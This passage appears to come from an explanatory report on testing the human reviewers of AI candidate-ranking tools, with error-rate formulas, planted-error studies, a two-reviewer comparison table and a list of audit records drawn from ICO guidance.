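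The test should count changed decisions rather than expressions of doubt, because a recruiter who notes that a score seems low but still rejects the candidate hasn't corrected the error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones, but they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a wrong AI rating, barely more than the 17% with a correct one.

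The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of the errors when the AI was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. An employer can therefore make its recruiters look better at catching errors than they are by planting obvious mistakes. Planting too many mistakes can have the same effect, because people pay more attention when they expect to find something.

Reviewers' detection rate may change when the tool changes. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, had 801 people review false matches from four comparable face recognition algorithms. The reviewers did worse when the algorithm's security setting was stricter, and their performance varied between algorithms. A better tool may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be the hardest for people to spot. The employer should repeat the test after every significant update.

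### When a review adds errors

Catching errors is only half of a reviewer's effect, because she can also overturn recommendations that were right. Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of its correct recommendations that she wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the errors she misses, and the second is the errors she adds. The review reduces the total only if she corrects more errors than she adds, which happens when *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*.

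Human review can add more errors than it removes. For example, a tool might be wrong 10% of the time, and a recruiter might catch 30% of its errors but wrongly overturn 5% of its correct recommendations. Of 1,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong, and she corrects 30 of them, leaving 70. She also overturns 45 of the 900 correct ones. There are now 115 errors, so her review has raised the error rate from 10% to 11.5%. An auditor might see her 75 overrides as evidence that the review works, but 45 of them were mistakes.

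Even if the reviewer catches 45% of the errors, the top of the interval from the planted-error test, this review doesn't reduce the total number of errors. At that rate, she corrects 45 errors and adds 45 new ones.

Correct recommendations are nine times as common as wrong ones here, so reducing *f* by one percentage point helps as much as raising *d* by nine. The test therefore needs the 160 files with correct recommendations to measure *f*. If the recruiters overturn eight of them, *f* is 5%, with an interval of about 3% to 10%. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the results show which AI systems found the most errors but not which would have improved the papers.

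Rearranging the condition shows that a review breaks even when the tool's error rate is *f*/(*d* + *f*). For this recruiter, that rate is 5/35, or about 14%. With the same *d* and *f*, her review reduces errors if the tool's error rate is higher than this and adds errors if it is lower. With a tool that is wrong 20% of the time, she would reduce the errors from 200 to 180. If the experts in *EduPanel* had acted on every disagreement, their break-even point would have been 10/54, or about 19%.

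The formula also shows what a second reviewer can do. Suppose two recruiters have the same *d* and *f* and make their mistakes independently.

| Who can override the tool (*e* = 10%) | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overturned | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recruiter | 30% | 5% | 11.5% |
| Either of two recruiters | 51% | 9.75% | 13.7% |
| Only both together | 9% | 0.25% | 9.3% |

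Letting either recruiter override the tool catches the most errors but gives the worst overall result. Requiring both to agree improves slightly on the tool alone but doubles the cost of review. In practice the differences would be smaller, because the same misleading CV may fool both recruiters. Requiring agreement also makes it much harder for one careful recruiter to reverse a wrong rejection, and regulators might reasonably ask whether either recruiter still has the authority to change a decision.

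### What counts as an error

The formula requires a standard for a good hire, which employers seldom have. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, proposes two outcomes in its hiring example: the later job performance of the people hired and the time it takes to hire them. Time to hire is easy to measure, but it improves if the recruiter skips the review. Employers care about performance, but it takes months to assess, depends partly on the manager, and can be observed only for people who were hired.

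Wrongful rejections are therefore almost impossible to detect. If the recruiter turns down someone who would have been excellent, no record will show it. Blind reviews and planted errors avoid this problem by using people's judgment as the standard, so they measure whether a recruiter agrees with careful colleagues. If those colleagues all undervalue career changers, the recruiter can make the same mistake and still score perfectly. The most direct remedy is to give one or two of the 12 interview places to randomly chosen low-scoring candidates and see how they do. Few hiring managers will like this, and it would take many vacancies to learn much.

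The formula also treats all errors alike, although a wrongful rejection may matter more than an unnecessary interview. Suppose that 40 of the 790 low-ranked applicants deserve an interview. A recruiter with the same detection rate and the same rate of false overrides would advance 12 of them, along with about 38 people who don't deserve one. Errors would rise from 40 to about 66. But if the employer has room for 50 more interviews, the interviewers can turn down the 38, and 12 good candidates get a chance they would otherwise have lost. This is worthwhile if missing a strong candidate is more than about three times as bad as holding an unnecessary interview. An employer with only 12 interview places in total can't do this.

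So a review can meet the legal test and still lower accuracy, because the test doesn't depend on whether the recruiter was right. The employer also can't defend an unlawful automatic rejection by showing that the software makes fewer mistakes than she does. To make the process both lawful and accurate, the employer in this case can start with the 45 sound recommendations she overturned.

### The records an auditor should ask for

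The ICO expects organisations to log overrides with the reasons for them and to document how they test the review, including the sampling method, the sample size, the target accuracy and the tolerance for error. The regulator's draft guidance on automated decisions also stresses records of how and when a person took part, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*. For a candidate ranking tool, an auditor should ask for:

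- **A decision log for every candidate**, with the score, the version of the tool, the times at which the recruiter opened the file and saw the score, her decision and reason, and the time at which the decision took effect. If she judged first, the log should keep her original judgment.
- **Workload records**, showing who reviewed on which days, how many files each person handled and what targets managers set.
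- **Overrides in both directions**, broken down by reviewer, score band, job and, where the law allows, group of candidates.
- **Planted-error tests**, with the files, the correct answers, the number of errors caught and the number of correct recommendations overturned. Percentages without counts are not enough.
- **Blind reviews and samples of rejected files**, with the method of selection and what happened to any good candidates they turned up.
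- **Training materials, reviewer permissions and screenshots** of what reviewers saw at the time, since a later redesign may have added the override button.
- **A history of changes to the tool**, with the date of the first test after each one.

The auditor should pick the rejected candidates to trace from the raw log herself, because an employer's own examples will come from the files that somebody read. She should also ask which tests reviewers failed and what the employer did next. The ICO suggests having a fallback ready, such as manual review while the developers repair the system. If the employer has tested its reviewers for two years and found no failures, the planted errors were probably too easy to spot.
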